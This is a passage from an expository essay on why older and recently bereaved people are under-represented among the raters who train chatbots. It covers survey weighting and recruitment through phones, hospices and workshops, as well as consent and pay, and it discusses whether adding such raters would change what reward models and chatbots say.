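But none of this proves that different raters would fix the problem. GPT-5's tendency to give advice could come from a part of its training without raters, and OpenAI's raters might have preferred solutions even if half of them had been widowed. The training text may also contribute. People widowed young probably wrote much of the forum text, and even the best-liked human replies on Reddit sometimes minimised the poster's distress, so a model that imitated them would too.

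Mourners' judgments would also have limits. One man who had talked to a simulation of his fiancée warned that newly bereaved people are not in the right frame of mind to see what might harm them. A widow might welcome a chatbot's company every night for the first month and later feel it had kept her from her friends. A company would have to ask her again a year later to learn whether an answer had helped.

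## Which ways of collecting data reach the people who are missing?

A company with too few older raters can give their answers more weight, which costs almost nothing, or recruit more of them. Survey researchers have long worked on this problem, and some now apply their methods to AI data. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of teaching slides, lists "missing annotators" (raters) as a form of coverage error.

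### What weighting can repair

Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters are over 65 and the company wants them to count for 20% of the result. Each older rater gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and each younger rater gets 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84. One older rater now counts for nearly five younger ones, so the result depends more on who those 50 people happen to be. A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted raters would give the same precision:

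effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here that is 1,000² / (50 × 4² + 950 × 0.842²), or about 679. The company paid 1,000 people but gets only the precision of a sample of about 679. The margin of error for the whole pool rises from about 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points, which most companies could accept. Weighting does not improve the estimate for older people, because it still comes from only 50 people.

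| Raters over 65, out of 1,000 | Effective sample size when they count for 20% | Margin of error for the older group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 215 | ±31 points |
| 50 | 679 | ±14 points |
| 100 | 900 | ±10 points |
| 200 | 1,000 | ±7 points |

Good surveys also lose precision when they weight their samples. Pew Research Center surveyed 9,750 American adults in May and June 2026 and gave a margin of error of 1.4 points, about the same as a simple random sample of 4,900 would have. Pew weights for many traits besides age, so the loss is not all due to older people.

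Weighting does not work for people who had no chance of taking part. *Ensuring Coverage of the Non-Internet Population in Probability-Based Panels* (Grotophorst, Dutwin and Bilgen, 2023) summarises a review of 15 large American studies that found hundreds of differences between online and offline households. For example, offline households were more religious, more isolated and more sceptical of science. In one comparison, 71% of internet users and 28% of non-users owned stocks.

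If one household in ten is offline, a survey of the other nine would put stock ownership at 71%, when the true figure is about 67%. Weighting by age and income might correct some of that four-point error. But a bank that applied the 71% figure to its offline customers would overestimate their stock ownership by 43 points.

### Tablets, telephones and paper

Some survey panels lend equipment to people who are offline. Pew did this in 2016, when it switched the members who answered on paper to web surveys. Staff phoned each person, mailed a tablet with a data plan to those who needed one, phoned again to take them through a practice survey, and offered free technical support afterwards.

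Only 41% of the 574 panel members who answered on paper switched to answering online, according to Pew Research Center's *Converting Mail Mode Panelists to Web and Measuring Their Early Internet Experiences* (2017). They had already agreed to answer surveys regularly, so a company approaching strangers should expect a lower figure. A survey the following year included 112 first-time internet users, and the margin of error for them was 9.3 points, compared with 2.0 for the full sample of 5,422.

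The LISS panel in the Netherlands has supplied computers and internet connections to households without them. In early 2010, about a tenth of its households had been offline when they were recruited. *Does the inclusion of non-internet households in a web panel* reports that people in these households were more likely to be older, to live alone or to have a migration background, so including them made the panel more representative of the Dutch population.

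More people stay offline because they don't need or want the internet than because of its cost, which limits how many of them free equipment can bring into survey panels. In a 2021 government survey that Grotophorst and colleagues cite, 58% of American households without internet at home said they had no need for it or no interest in it, while 18% said it was too expensive. European studies found that offline households joined panels less often than online ones even when the equipment was free.

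Grotophorst and colleagues therefore prefer to let people answer by phone. They work for NORC, a research organisation that runs a panel of this kind, AmeriSpeak, so they have an interest in the conclusion. NORC invites households by mail, by phone and in person, and lets members choose whether to answer on the web or by phone. It reports that 16% of the households it recruited are "non-Internet", more than the national share, but its count includes people who go online only with a mobile phone.

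People can answer differently by phone than when typing alone, as may have happened with France's two loneliness estimates. Grotophorst and colleagues consider this a smaller error than leaving out people who are offline.

Pew now also interviews some people by phone, including 286 of the 9,750 respondents in the 2026 survey. Of the panel members it contacted for that survey, 87% responded, but the response rate was only 3% when Pew included everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out.

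Panels also leave out some groups by design. LISS samples private households (Scherpenzeel 2009, *Start of the LISS panel*), so it excludes people in nursing homes and prisons. A panel can also have too few people from smaller groups. For a 2022 survey of technology use among people over 50, AARP drew on AmeriSpeak but added people who had volunteered for other panels to reach its targets for Hispanic and Asian American respondents. Recently widowed men over 80 would be harder to find than either group.

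Researchers built these panels for survey questions, and comparing chatbot answers by phone would be harder than answering those. An interviewer reading at 150 words a minute needs nearly three minutes for two 200-word answers, so ten comparisons would take about half an hour. By the end of the second answer, the listener may have forgotten the first. It would probably work better to read one short answer and ask whether it was clear and what was missing.

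Paper could suit this work better than it suits surveys. Pew stopped using it because posted questionnaires are slow and can't easily adapt to earlier replies. But a booklet of twenty printed pairs doesn't need to adapt, and a company that takes months to train a model could wait a few weeks for the post. A booklet wouldn't let people talk with the model, though, and people who can't read the print couldn't use it.

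### Raters with a helper beside them

Meta had to help some raters over 55 by video call when it collected Community Alignment. A helper in the room could do more, such as typing for someone with a tremor or reading a long answer aloud.

*Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (2026) describes a session of this sort, though the session's purpose was to test a product. The researchers first interviewed two community board members and three residents, then built a chatbot that people could talk to. Thirty-five residents came to a 90-minute workshop, tried the chatbot on set tasks and filled in surveys before and after. Organisers can therefore bring dozens of older people together to try a chatbot, at least where those people already live near one another and the organisers know the place.

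Staff time is probably the largest cost. Suppose one helper supports four people in a 90-minute session, and each person compares ten pairs of answers. A hundred raters would need 25 sessions, or about 38 hours of staff time, not counting travel and set-up, and would produce 1,000 comparisons. That is far fewer than the 1.4 million Meta collected for Llama 2, but it may be enough to find out what older raters object to.

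Helpers can also distort the results. If a rater asks what "beneficiary" means and the helper explains, the answer on the screen will seem clearer than it is. A good procedure would have the helper write the question down before replying, because the question shows where the answer on the screen was unclear.

### Hospices, libraries, congregations and prisons

A company that wants newly bereaved raters could recruit them through a hospice, since searching a platform of thousands of people might turn up only five. Hospices know who has died and when, and American ones usually stay in touch with the family for about a year. The company could therefore choose which stage of grief to recruit from, instead of taking whoever turned up.

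Libraries reach a different group, people who come in for help with an online form. Congregations include many older widows and the religious people who were scarce in PRISM. In each case, someone the person already trusts makes the introduction, which matters to people who have learned to hang up on strangers asking for information.

This trust has drawbacks. A hospice would rightly refuse to share families' names, so its staff would have to send the invitations, and they might skip the angriest or most distressed families. A widow may also agree to take part because she feels she owes the nurses something.

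People recruited at the same place tend to be alike, and this reduces the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of raters, m is the number from each site, and ρ measures how alike people from one site are, from 0 (no more alike than people from different sites) to 1 (identical). With 200 raters from ten hospices and a ρ of only 0.05, the effective size is 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 103. With five raters from each of forty hospices, it would be about 167. It is therefore better to spread the same number of raters across more sites, although every extra hospice means another agreement to negotiate.

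Prisons are the hardest place to recruit, because a prisoner may not feel free to refuse. American rules for federally funded research require assurance that parole boards will ignore whether a prisoner took part, and they forbid rewards so attractive in prison conditions that people would overlook the risks. A company paying for its own data may not be bound by those rules, but it could follow them anyway. Researchers can also reach former prisoners through housing and employment charities. Former prisoners are freer to refuse, though their memories of prison may be years old.

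### People who would rather talk

Recording speech is an obvious way to collect data from people who find typing slow or painful, and researchers have recorded many older speakers. *Discourse Processing in Healthy Aging in the United States* (Wright and Capilouto, 2017) contains recordings and transcripts of nearly 500 adults aged 20 to 90, each doing up to 11 speaking tasks, along with tests of their memory and attention.

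Other researchers have collected older people's writing directly. For *Dataset on cognitive and social well‑being of older adults*, more than 2,000 North Americans aged 55 to 84 wrote life stories between 2019 and 2022 and reported their loneliness and the size of their social networks. Web text seldom comes with such information about its writers.

There is more data from older people than the shortage of older raters might suggest. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 190 data sets gathered from disabled and older people between 1984 and 2021. It found older adults particularly well represented, partly because it set out to include their data. Anyone could download 84 of the data sets and 41 were available on request, but the other 65 offered no way to obtain them.

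These recordings and stories are in older people's own words, so they could supply realistic requests for testing a chatbot or examples of how people of 80 describe a problem. They do not include judgments of a chatbot's answers. To collect those, someone would have to play or read the answers aloud, record what people said about them, and convert remarks like "that's no use to me, I haven't got a printer" into training data.

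Voice recording can still leave out people who read poorly. Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded speech, has relied largely on volunteers reading sentences from a screen. People with little schooling need spoken questions instead, probably asked by a person.

### A rater pool of people over 50

The Older Adult Annotator Demographic and Attitudinal Survey is evidence that researchers can recruit older raters in large numbers. Mark Díaz, a computing researcher, developed the survey and released the data in 2020 on Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. According to *Modeling the Role of AI Bias on Aging Anxiety* (2025), 1,483 people responded. All were 50 or older, and the oldest were in their nineties. They answered questions about their fears of ageing and their experience of age discrimination, including in technology.

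Díaz's earlier work on sentiment analysis, software that labels text as positive or negative, gives a reason to recruit such people. Companies use this software to gauge opinion about products and policies. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) took 121 sentences containing "old" from a community of older bloggers and replaced the word with "young". Across 15 tools, the "young" versions were 66% more likely to be labelled positive. Much of this software learns from text that people have labelled, so the labellers' attitudes to age may affect its results.

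*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) analysed sentiment ratings by 1,481 people, almost certainly the same pool. They gave 59,240 ratings to 14,071 pieces of text, or 40 ratings per person and about four per text. The pool had far more older raters than either PRISM or Community Alignment.

Developers commonly combine several people's ratings by majority vote. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well each person's ratings agreed with the majority's, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). About a third of the raters, more than 450 people, had very low scores. Some of them were probably careless, but agreement also differed by race. It averaged 0.42 for white raters and 0.37 for Black raters, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, so the majority vote represented Black raters'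 judgments less well.

A developer could therefore recruit 1,500 older people and still lose the views of many of them when it combines their ratings. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that developers publish each rater's answers separately, include the rater's background where they can do so responsibly, and explain how they chose the raters.

These ratings predate ChatGPT, and the raters only had to judge whether a text was positive, which takes seconds. Rating a page of pension advice takes much longer, and some of the same people might not have finished. The pool also included only people aged 50 and over, and we can't tell from its size whether any of them were offline.

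### Groups that write the rules

A company that trains with AI feedback needs a source for its principles. In *STELA*, a Google DeepMind study, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) asked small groups of Americans to discuss how a chatbot should behave and turned what they said into rules.

Experts first listed hurtful things that people say online about each group. The researchers then had one chatbot provoke another on those themes and picked six to ten of the resulting conversations for each session, leaving out any that were plainly harmless or vile. Participants rated these conversations and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the conversations by video for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and rated them again. Two researchers separately turned the participants' comments into rules. For example, a complaint about a "judgmental and mean" reply became a rule against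 being rude or judgmental. Experts on each group checked that the rules matched what participants had said.

Forty-four people took part in eight sessions between December 2022 and March 2023. Each received $150, or $75 an hour, so participants' pay totaled about $6,600. The moderator, experts and recruiting firm would have cost extra.

The resulting 38 rules emphasized different things from the rules developers had published. The researchers sorted all the rules by purpose, counting some under more than one.

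| Purpose of the rule | STELA groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Be helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Avoid harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Be humble about what it knows | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |

The conversations were all about prejudice, which may explain why the groups cared so much about impartiality. A rule's purpose also doesn't show how strongly people felt about it. The two researchers included a rule even if only one of them had noted it, so a single participant's remark could become a rule.

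The four groups were women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. They included a range of ages, but none was for older or widowed people. Two of the rules would still suit both. One is that the chatbot should not "dismiss or minimise the user's feelings or experience", a fault that raters found in some replies to bereaved people. The other is that it should not assume anything users haven't said about themselves, which would rule out assuming that a woman of 81 needs her son's help.

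Someone could run the same process with widows. The sessions would need to be in person or by phone to include those who aren't online, and the sample conversations should cover things widows deal with, such as bank letters and condolences.

*CALMA* (2025) lets a community choose the criteria for judging answers before anyone judges them. It has been tried with two populations as a proof of concept. A company might ask raters which answer is more "helpful", but widowed people might prefer to judge whether an answer hurried them. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), community members and experts in the field help to write tests for health chatbots and judge the answers. For advice on survivor's benefits, a pensions adviser could check the figures while widows judged whether they could follow them.

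### Lessons in using ChatGPT

OpenAI already brings older people together in person. In September 2025 it announced a multi-year programme with AARP and its affiliate Older Adults Technology Services (OATS) (*Partnering with AARP to help keep older adults safe online*, 2025). The first product was a video on using ChatGPT to spot scams. The organisations had worked together since 2024 on a $2 million fund, with support from Microsoft.

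The 2026 workshops are part of this programme. OpenAI Academy's *AI Skills Jam for Older Adults* advertises a free four-hour session in Miami on 16 September to help people use ChatGPT "confidently, safely, and practically". People could register online or by phoning a helpline, so they didn't need internet access to sign up.

The workshops teach older people, so information moves from the company to them. Collecting their judgments would mean asking them which of two answers they preferred, recording the reply with their consent, and using it to train or test a model. The workshops might produce some data indirectly if people go home and start using ChatGPT, but someone who tried it and hated it would add almost none.

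OpenAI could also collect data at the workshops. If each of the 1,000 people expected to attend were paid to stay another half hour and compare ten pairs of answers, OpenAI would have 10,000 comparisons from older people. OATS has taught at more than 70 partner sites in New York City alone, so it has the staff and premises to reach more. However, the people who attend want to learn about ChatGPT and would be more favourable to it than those who stayed at home. An organiser would also need to keep the lesson and the data collection separate, so that nobody felt they had to give data in return for being taught.

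### Consent, pay and speaking for others

Data about a rare combination of traits can identify a person even without a name. "Widow, 82, husband died in March, speaks Croatian" might describe only one person in a town. Kamikubo and colleagues warn that people with unusual data are easier to re-identify, and that information collected to make AI fairer to disabled people could be used to detect their disabilities and discriminate against them. A list of recently bereaved older people could also help scammers find targets.

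This conflicts with the advice to publish each rater's answers and background. A reasonable compromise is to publish broad categories, such as "widowed within the past two years", and to let only approved researchers see the rest. Bereaved people also talk about the dead and about relatives who never agreed to take part, so names and identifying details need to be removed before anyone else reads a transcript.

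Someone who signs a consent form three weeks after a funeral may feel differently later. It is hard to remove one person's words from a model after training, so asking for consent again some months later, before training, would protect people better than a right to withdraw afterwards. Researchers may have to check consent at every session with a person who has dementia, and a carer's permission should not override that person's obvious wish to stop.

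Charities for widows might offer their members' time for free, believing that it will help other widows. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) argues for paying participants, because a project that doesn't pay can call itself participatory while only taking what it needs from people. STELA's rate of $75 an hour is decent, but pay can cause problems for poorer people. Americans on Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for older and disabled people with very little money, can lose part of it if they earn more than $85 in a month. Organisers should warn people about such limits beforehand and offer to spread the payments over several months.

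Paying people for their data does not give them a say in what happens to it. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024), which is about speakers of less prestigious kinds of language, recommends that communities share decisions about how developers use their data and have the chance to own models. Ziems and colleagues doubt that this will happen on its own, because most developers have little incentive to share control. An organisation such as a hospice network has some bargaining power, because it could refuse access unless the company agreed to report which complaints it had acted on.

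Whether a few people can speak for millions depends on what they are asked to do. A small group is quite good at discovering that a phrase can hurt. Suppose one widow in ten objects to being told that her husband is "in a better place". A random sample of twelve widows would include at least one who objects 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²), and a sample of 44 would do so 99% of the time. But twelve people are too few to measure reliably how many the phrase hurts, because the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way.

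A company can use small groups to find problems, then ask about those problems in a larger probability sample that includes people who answer by phone. It should report how many people took part, how it found them, and where they disagreed, instead of announcing what "older people" want. Ziems and colleagues also argue for recording disagreement within a community instead of assuming it has a single preference. *CALMA* warns that a community's more dominant members can crowd out the rest. In a widows' group, for example, people who have been coming for ten years could do most of the talking while a woman whose husband died last month says nothing.

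## Does adding their judgments change what a model says?

Recruiting more older raters may barely change a chatbot's answers. Suppose 80% of older raters prefer answer A to answer B, but only 30% of other raters do. If older raters make up 5% of the pool, A gets 32.5% of the votes (0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 30%). Raising their share to 20% gives A 40% of the votes, so B still wins.

The group would have to make up 40% of raters to produce a tie. People over 65 are about 23% of American adults, so a pool that matched the adult population would still choose B.

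### What a reward model learns from a split vote

Developers call the program that learns to score answers from raters' choices a reward model. If it fits these votes exactly, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of A's votes divided by B's:

r_A − r_B = ln(share for A / share for B)

| Group's share of raters | Votes for A | r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32.5% | −0.73 |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 |
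| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | +0.41 |

The extra raters do have an effect, since they cut B's lead by almost half. Whether a user would notice depends on how strongly the developer then pushes the chatbot towards high scores. In a standard set-up, the developer also penalises the chatbot for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and a constant β sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the odds of the chatbot giving A instead of B are

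(odds before training) × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

If the chatbot started out equally likely to give A or B, then with a β of 0.1 it would give A about once in 1,500 answers when the group made up 5% of raters, and about once in 60 when it made up 20%. In either case, most users would only ever see B. With a β of 1, the chatbot would give A as often as raters chose it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a single score per answer also doesn't record whether raters disagreed.

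A reward model scores an answer together with the question, so a small group can still change which answers it favours on some subjects. Suppose widowed people are 5% of all raters but 60% of those who rate answers about survivor's pensions. A would then win 60% of the votes on that subject, and the reward model could learn to favour A there and B elsewhere. Recruiting a group is therefore most likely to change answers to questions that mainly its members ask. It helps if raters can bring their own questions, as they could in PRISM and Community Alignment.

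### Separate, personalised and distributional training

A developer could train a separate reward model on the group's ratings alone. It would put A ahead by 1.39, and a chatbot trained on it would usually give A. The developer would need enough ratings from the group to train on, and would have to decide which users get that version.

Personalised training lets the score depend on the individual, usually through that person's earlier choices. An 80-year-old woman and a 25-year-old man who like long explanations would both get them. The method needs several choices from each person, so Community Alignment, where the median rater made 67 comparisons, suits it better than PRISM, where the median was 19. The method has no earlier choices to use when someone opens a chatbot for the first time.

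In distributional training, the reward model predicts how people's opinions of an answer are distributed. A developer can then see the split but still needs a rule for choosing an answer. A majority rule selects B, while a rule that maximizes the share satisfied in the least satisfied group selects A, because A suits at least 30% of each group and B suits only 20% of the smaller one. If the smaller group is a fifth of the population, choosing A goes against the preference of 60% of people.

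Several people have to rate the same answers to show how much their judgments vary. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, which Zhang and colleagues say no earlier preference data set offered. But only 7.6% of its raters were 55 or over. If each prompt's raters matched that share, a group of ten would include fewer than one older person on average, too few to show how older people were divided on any single prompt.

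### Answers that raters never see

None of these methods works if the answer a group would prefer is missing from the choices. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." If all four replies are secular ones about how healing takes time, a religious widow can only choose the one she minds least. The data will then record a preference for one secular reply over three others and contain nothing about faith.

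The researchers compared people's choices with models' usual answers to find out how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to reflect different values, and the fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

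The main analysis used two scales that account for much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing individual self-expression. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales and averaged near the middle.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests in their own words, and used GPT-4o to judge which values each answer leaned towards. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The other 59% preferred answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any model gave.

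The 59% figure comes from hand-picked answers that differed more than a user would normally see, and the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose Llama's ordinary answer, so it doesn't mean that 59% of people dislike what chatbots tell them. It also combines all ages, so it can't show whether older people were more likely to be among the 59%. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

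Developers usually get answers to compare by running one or more models several times with some randomness, which changes the wording more than the values. Across the models, only 15% of sets of four answers included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included one that emphasised security.

### Asking for different answers

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to ask one model to write all four answers together and to tell it that the answers should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

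| Chance that four answers include at least one that is ... | Ordinary sampling | Asking for different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Concerned with security | 30% | 53% |

A rater who worked through 20 requests would have a traditional answer to choose from about 12 times instead of three.

The researchers also tested whether this changes what a model learns. They prepared three sets of answers to PRISM's opening questions: ordinary answers from one Llama model, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from one Llama model. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the answer closer to a single value, such as tradition. The researchers then adapted two Llama models to these choices in several ways and compared each result with the original model.

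Further training with either set of ordinary answers left the models' win rates close to 50%, the level that would mean nothing had changed. Training with the varied answers raised win rates to around 70% to 90%. One model asked for variety did better than 21 models answering independently.

This is stronger evidence than the pooling example that recruiting raters can fail to change a model. In effect, every rater in the experiment wanted the same thing, but the models barely changed because they had so few examples of it to learn from. A company could fill its pool with religious widows and see little change in its model if all the condolence messages they had to choose from were secular. Llama could write traditional answers when asked for variety, so a shortage of such text in its pretraining corpus was not the main obstacle.

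GPT-4o both chose the answers and scored the results. On 120 comparisons that the researchers had labelled by hand, it was right 86% of the time about tradition and 78% about security. The experiment also didn't use older people's choices. They may care about things that a request for "diverse values" would not bring out, such as whether an answer assumes that the reader owns a printer. A developer would first have to learn from older people that this mattered, and then ask the model for answers that differed in that way.

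### Training on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, comes closest to a direct test with real people. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers on gender-related subjects from a model with no safety training. The raters judged toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities. The team then trained versions of seven fairly small models on ratings from one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group.

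Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white and Black people's ratings differed by a similar amount. So the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour. But these comparisons replaced one group entirely with another. If the effect is proportional, raising a group from 5% to 20% of raters would shift the result by less than one point.

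A higher score is not necessarily better, because GPT-4o mini did the scoring and may rate emotional awareness more like liberal or white raters do. In the original ratings, Black people judged the same answers to be more emotionally aware than white people did.

Ali and colleagues did not train a model on older people's ratings. They found that age made a clear difference only to ratings of helpfulness, and their training experiments focused on toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters aged 51 to 60 found the answers 40.6% less helpful than the youngest raters did. This figure comes from a regression and probably describes odds, not average scores. The researchers acknowledge that the study had too few older adults. They did not test whether training on older people's ratings would produce answers that older people find more helpful.

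They did test how to combine ratings when people disagree, which matters for a small group. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, with an average of about three raters per answer.

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| The average for each answer | 22.9 |
| The majority's rating | 15.8 |
| One rater's, chosen at random | 14.6 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

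Keeping every rating also gave the models more examples to learn from, but that can't explain the whole advantage. Averaging worked much better than majority vote, even though both left one rating per answer. With three raters per answer, an older person who disagrees with two younger ones has no influence on a majority vote, but her rating still changes the average. A company that has paid to recruit her can preserve her influence at no extra cost by averaging the ratings.

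### Gains for people over 75 and rural residents

Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSurvey*, avoided the pooling problem by telling the model whose answer to predict. They gave three small open models extra training on about 44,000 passages of interview dialogue and 411,000 survey records, mostly from the United States, Europe and China. They then trained the models on particular tasks. In one, a model received a Chinese person's age, education, income and other traits, and predicted whether the person's attitude to a subject such as public services was positive, neutral or negative.

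The extra training raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on this task from 37%, barely above chance, to 57%. GPT-4o scored 43% when shown a few examples. Lin and colleagues report that the gains were especially large for people aged 76 and over, rural residents and people on low and middle incomes.

The result for rural residents is probably based on more people than the result for the very old. In the project's questionnaire data, 2,743 of the 6,043 entries came from rural residents and only 12 from people aged 76 or over, while two-thirds came from people under 36. The attitude task used a separate set of 161 interviews, which can't have included many people over 75 either. With so few people in that age group, a few predictions that were right by chance could look like a large gain.

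Predicting people's attitudes is also different from serving them. A model could become better at guessing that a 78-year-old farmer is unhappy with local clinics without giving him clearer directions to one. AlignSurvey shows that data from a neglected group can help a model imitate that group, which is useful for survey research, but it did not test the advice that models give.

### Passing for the whole pool, failing within a group

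Pooling can also affect AI feedback. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether a model is a good enough substitute for a human rater. The test takes three people's ratings of the same item, replaces one with the model's, and compares how well the three ratings agree before and after. It repeats this with many random selections of items and raters. By default, a model passes if the results show with reasonable confidence that the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%.

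They also simulated a pool of raters in which a larger and a smaller group judged differently. Models that followed the larger group usually passed. Models that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if they were more consistent than the human raters. So if widows were the smaller group, a model that reproduced their judgments perfectly could still fail the test.

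The researchers then used real ratings of how safe 350 chatbot conversations were. Each conversation had 123 raters, whom the researchers divided into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed for the whole pool: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and much smaller Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed among Latino raters, and Luna also failed in two other groups.

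The failures were narrow, and some would be likely with so many tests. If the results were independent, a model with a 90% chance of passing in each of 13 groups would pass in all 13 only about a quarter of the time. The oldest age group was "Gen X+", which includes people in their forties, so the test is weak evidence about people over 65.

Still, the method would suit older people. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough, each rated by at least three members of the group. A company could therefore check a model against older people's judgments with roughly 300 ratings, far fewer than it would need to train a reward model. It could collect that many in a few workshops.

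### If age makes little difference

All of this assumes that older people would choose different answers. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* provides evidence against that, since its raters' choices varied little by age, gender or nationality. If that holds more widely, older raters would mostly vote like the others, and adding them would change the outcome of few votes.

The same study found a much larger difference between people and models. It required 25 models to recommend one of two actions in each of 2,262 dilemmas. Even when people were evenly divided, a model gave the same recommendation in more than 91% of its attempts on average. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time, so a user who switched chatbots would rarely get a different view.

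When at least eight in ten raters agreed, some of the leading models also recommended the opposite in 15% to 20% of cases. In one dilemma, a manager who was as afraid of layoffs as the rest of the team asked whether to admit it. Nine in ten raters advised hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it. A widower who would rather keep his composure at work might also be advised to show his feelings, whatever the ages of the people who rated the model.

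These dilemmas concerned empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotional control, where age may matter less than it does for religion or technology. The researchers also told the models to commit to one action, while in normal use the models might have set out both sides. But the results fit the earlier finding that the gap between models and people in general is much larger than the additional gap for older people. If so, making better use of all raters' judgments might help older users more than changing the raters' age mix.

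Ratings may also hide real differences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have no settled preference and make one up when asked. Raters may also understand the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and a third easy to act on. The older raters who found answers less helpful in Ali and colleagues' study may have been using a different standard, which more ratings on the same scale would not reveal.

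Removing inconsistent raters can change the result considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues did so, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. An older rater who struggles with the rating page may click inconsistently even though her opinions are firm. A company that filtered her out would lose someone it had worked especially hard to recruit. Asking her the same question again by phone would show whether the inconsistency came from her opinion or from the page.

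### Should a model match a group's opinions?

The case for matching people's opinions is strongest when a model is supposed to represent them. If a council uses simulated residents to test a plan, their opinions should resemble those of the real residents, including those over 75. There is also a case for matching in ordinary chatbots, because a chatbot that always favours one side of a genuine disagreement pushes millions of users towards it. Older people whose views are less common among raters would have reason to object.

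A model could improve its representativeness score without giving better advice. A widow asking about her pension needs the correct rule, which doesn't depend on her age group's opinion of the pension system. Even on questions of value, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* does not argue that a chatbot should copy the spread of human opinion. If seven in ten people would sell the house and three would keep it, it would be strange for a chatbot to choose its advice at random in those proportions.

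Using age to guess what someone wants also leads to mistakes. In the example of answers A and B, suppose the group that mostly prefers A is people over 65, who make up 20% of users. Giving everyone B suits 60% of users. Giving A to everyone over 65 and B to everyone else suits 72%, but 20% of the older users and 30% of the younger ones still get the wrong answer. Asking each person which they want could suit nearly everyone, though each would have to answer a short question.

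The guess also depends on knowing the user's age, and models are poor at inferring it. In AlignSurvey, GPT-4o read part of an interview and picked the right one of seven age bands 37% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 51%. A chatbot that adjusted its views to a user's apparent age would often get the age wrong.

A chatbot could offer the person struggling with a loss a few kind words that suit believers and non-believers, then ask what would help. If she mentions her church, it can respond to that. This approach uses what she has said about herself, and it works equally well for a religious woman of 30 and an atheist of 85.

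But a chatbot can't ask about everything, and someone new to it may not know that she can request a slower explanation. She will get the default, so raters' judgments still matter in setting it. A simple vote is a poor way to do this because it counts a mild preference the same as an urgent need. A younger user who gets step-by-step instructions he didn't want loses a few seconds skimming them, while an 82-year-old who gets a summary she can't follow may fill in her pension form wrongly and wait months for the money.
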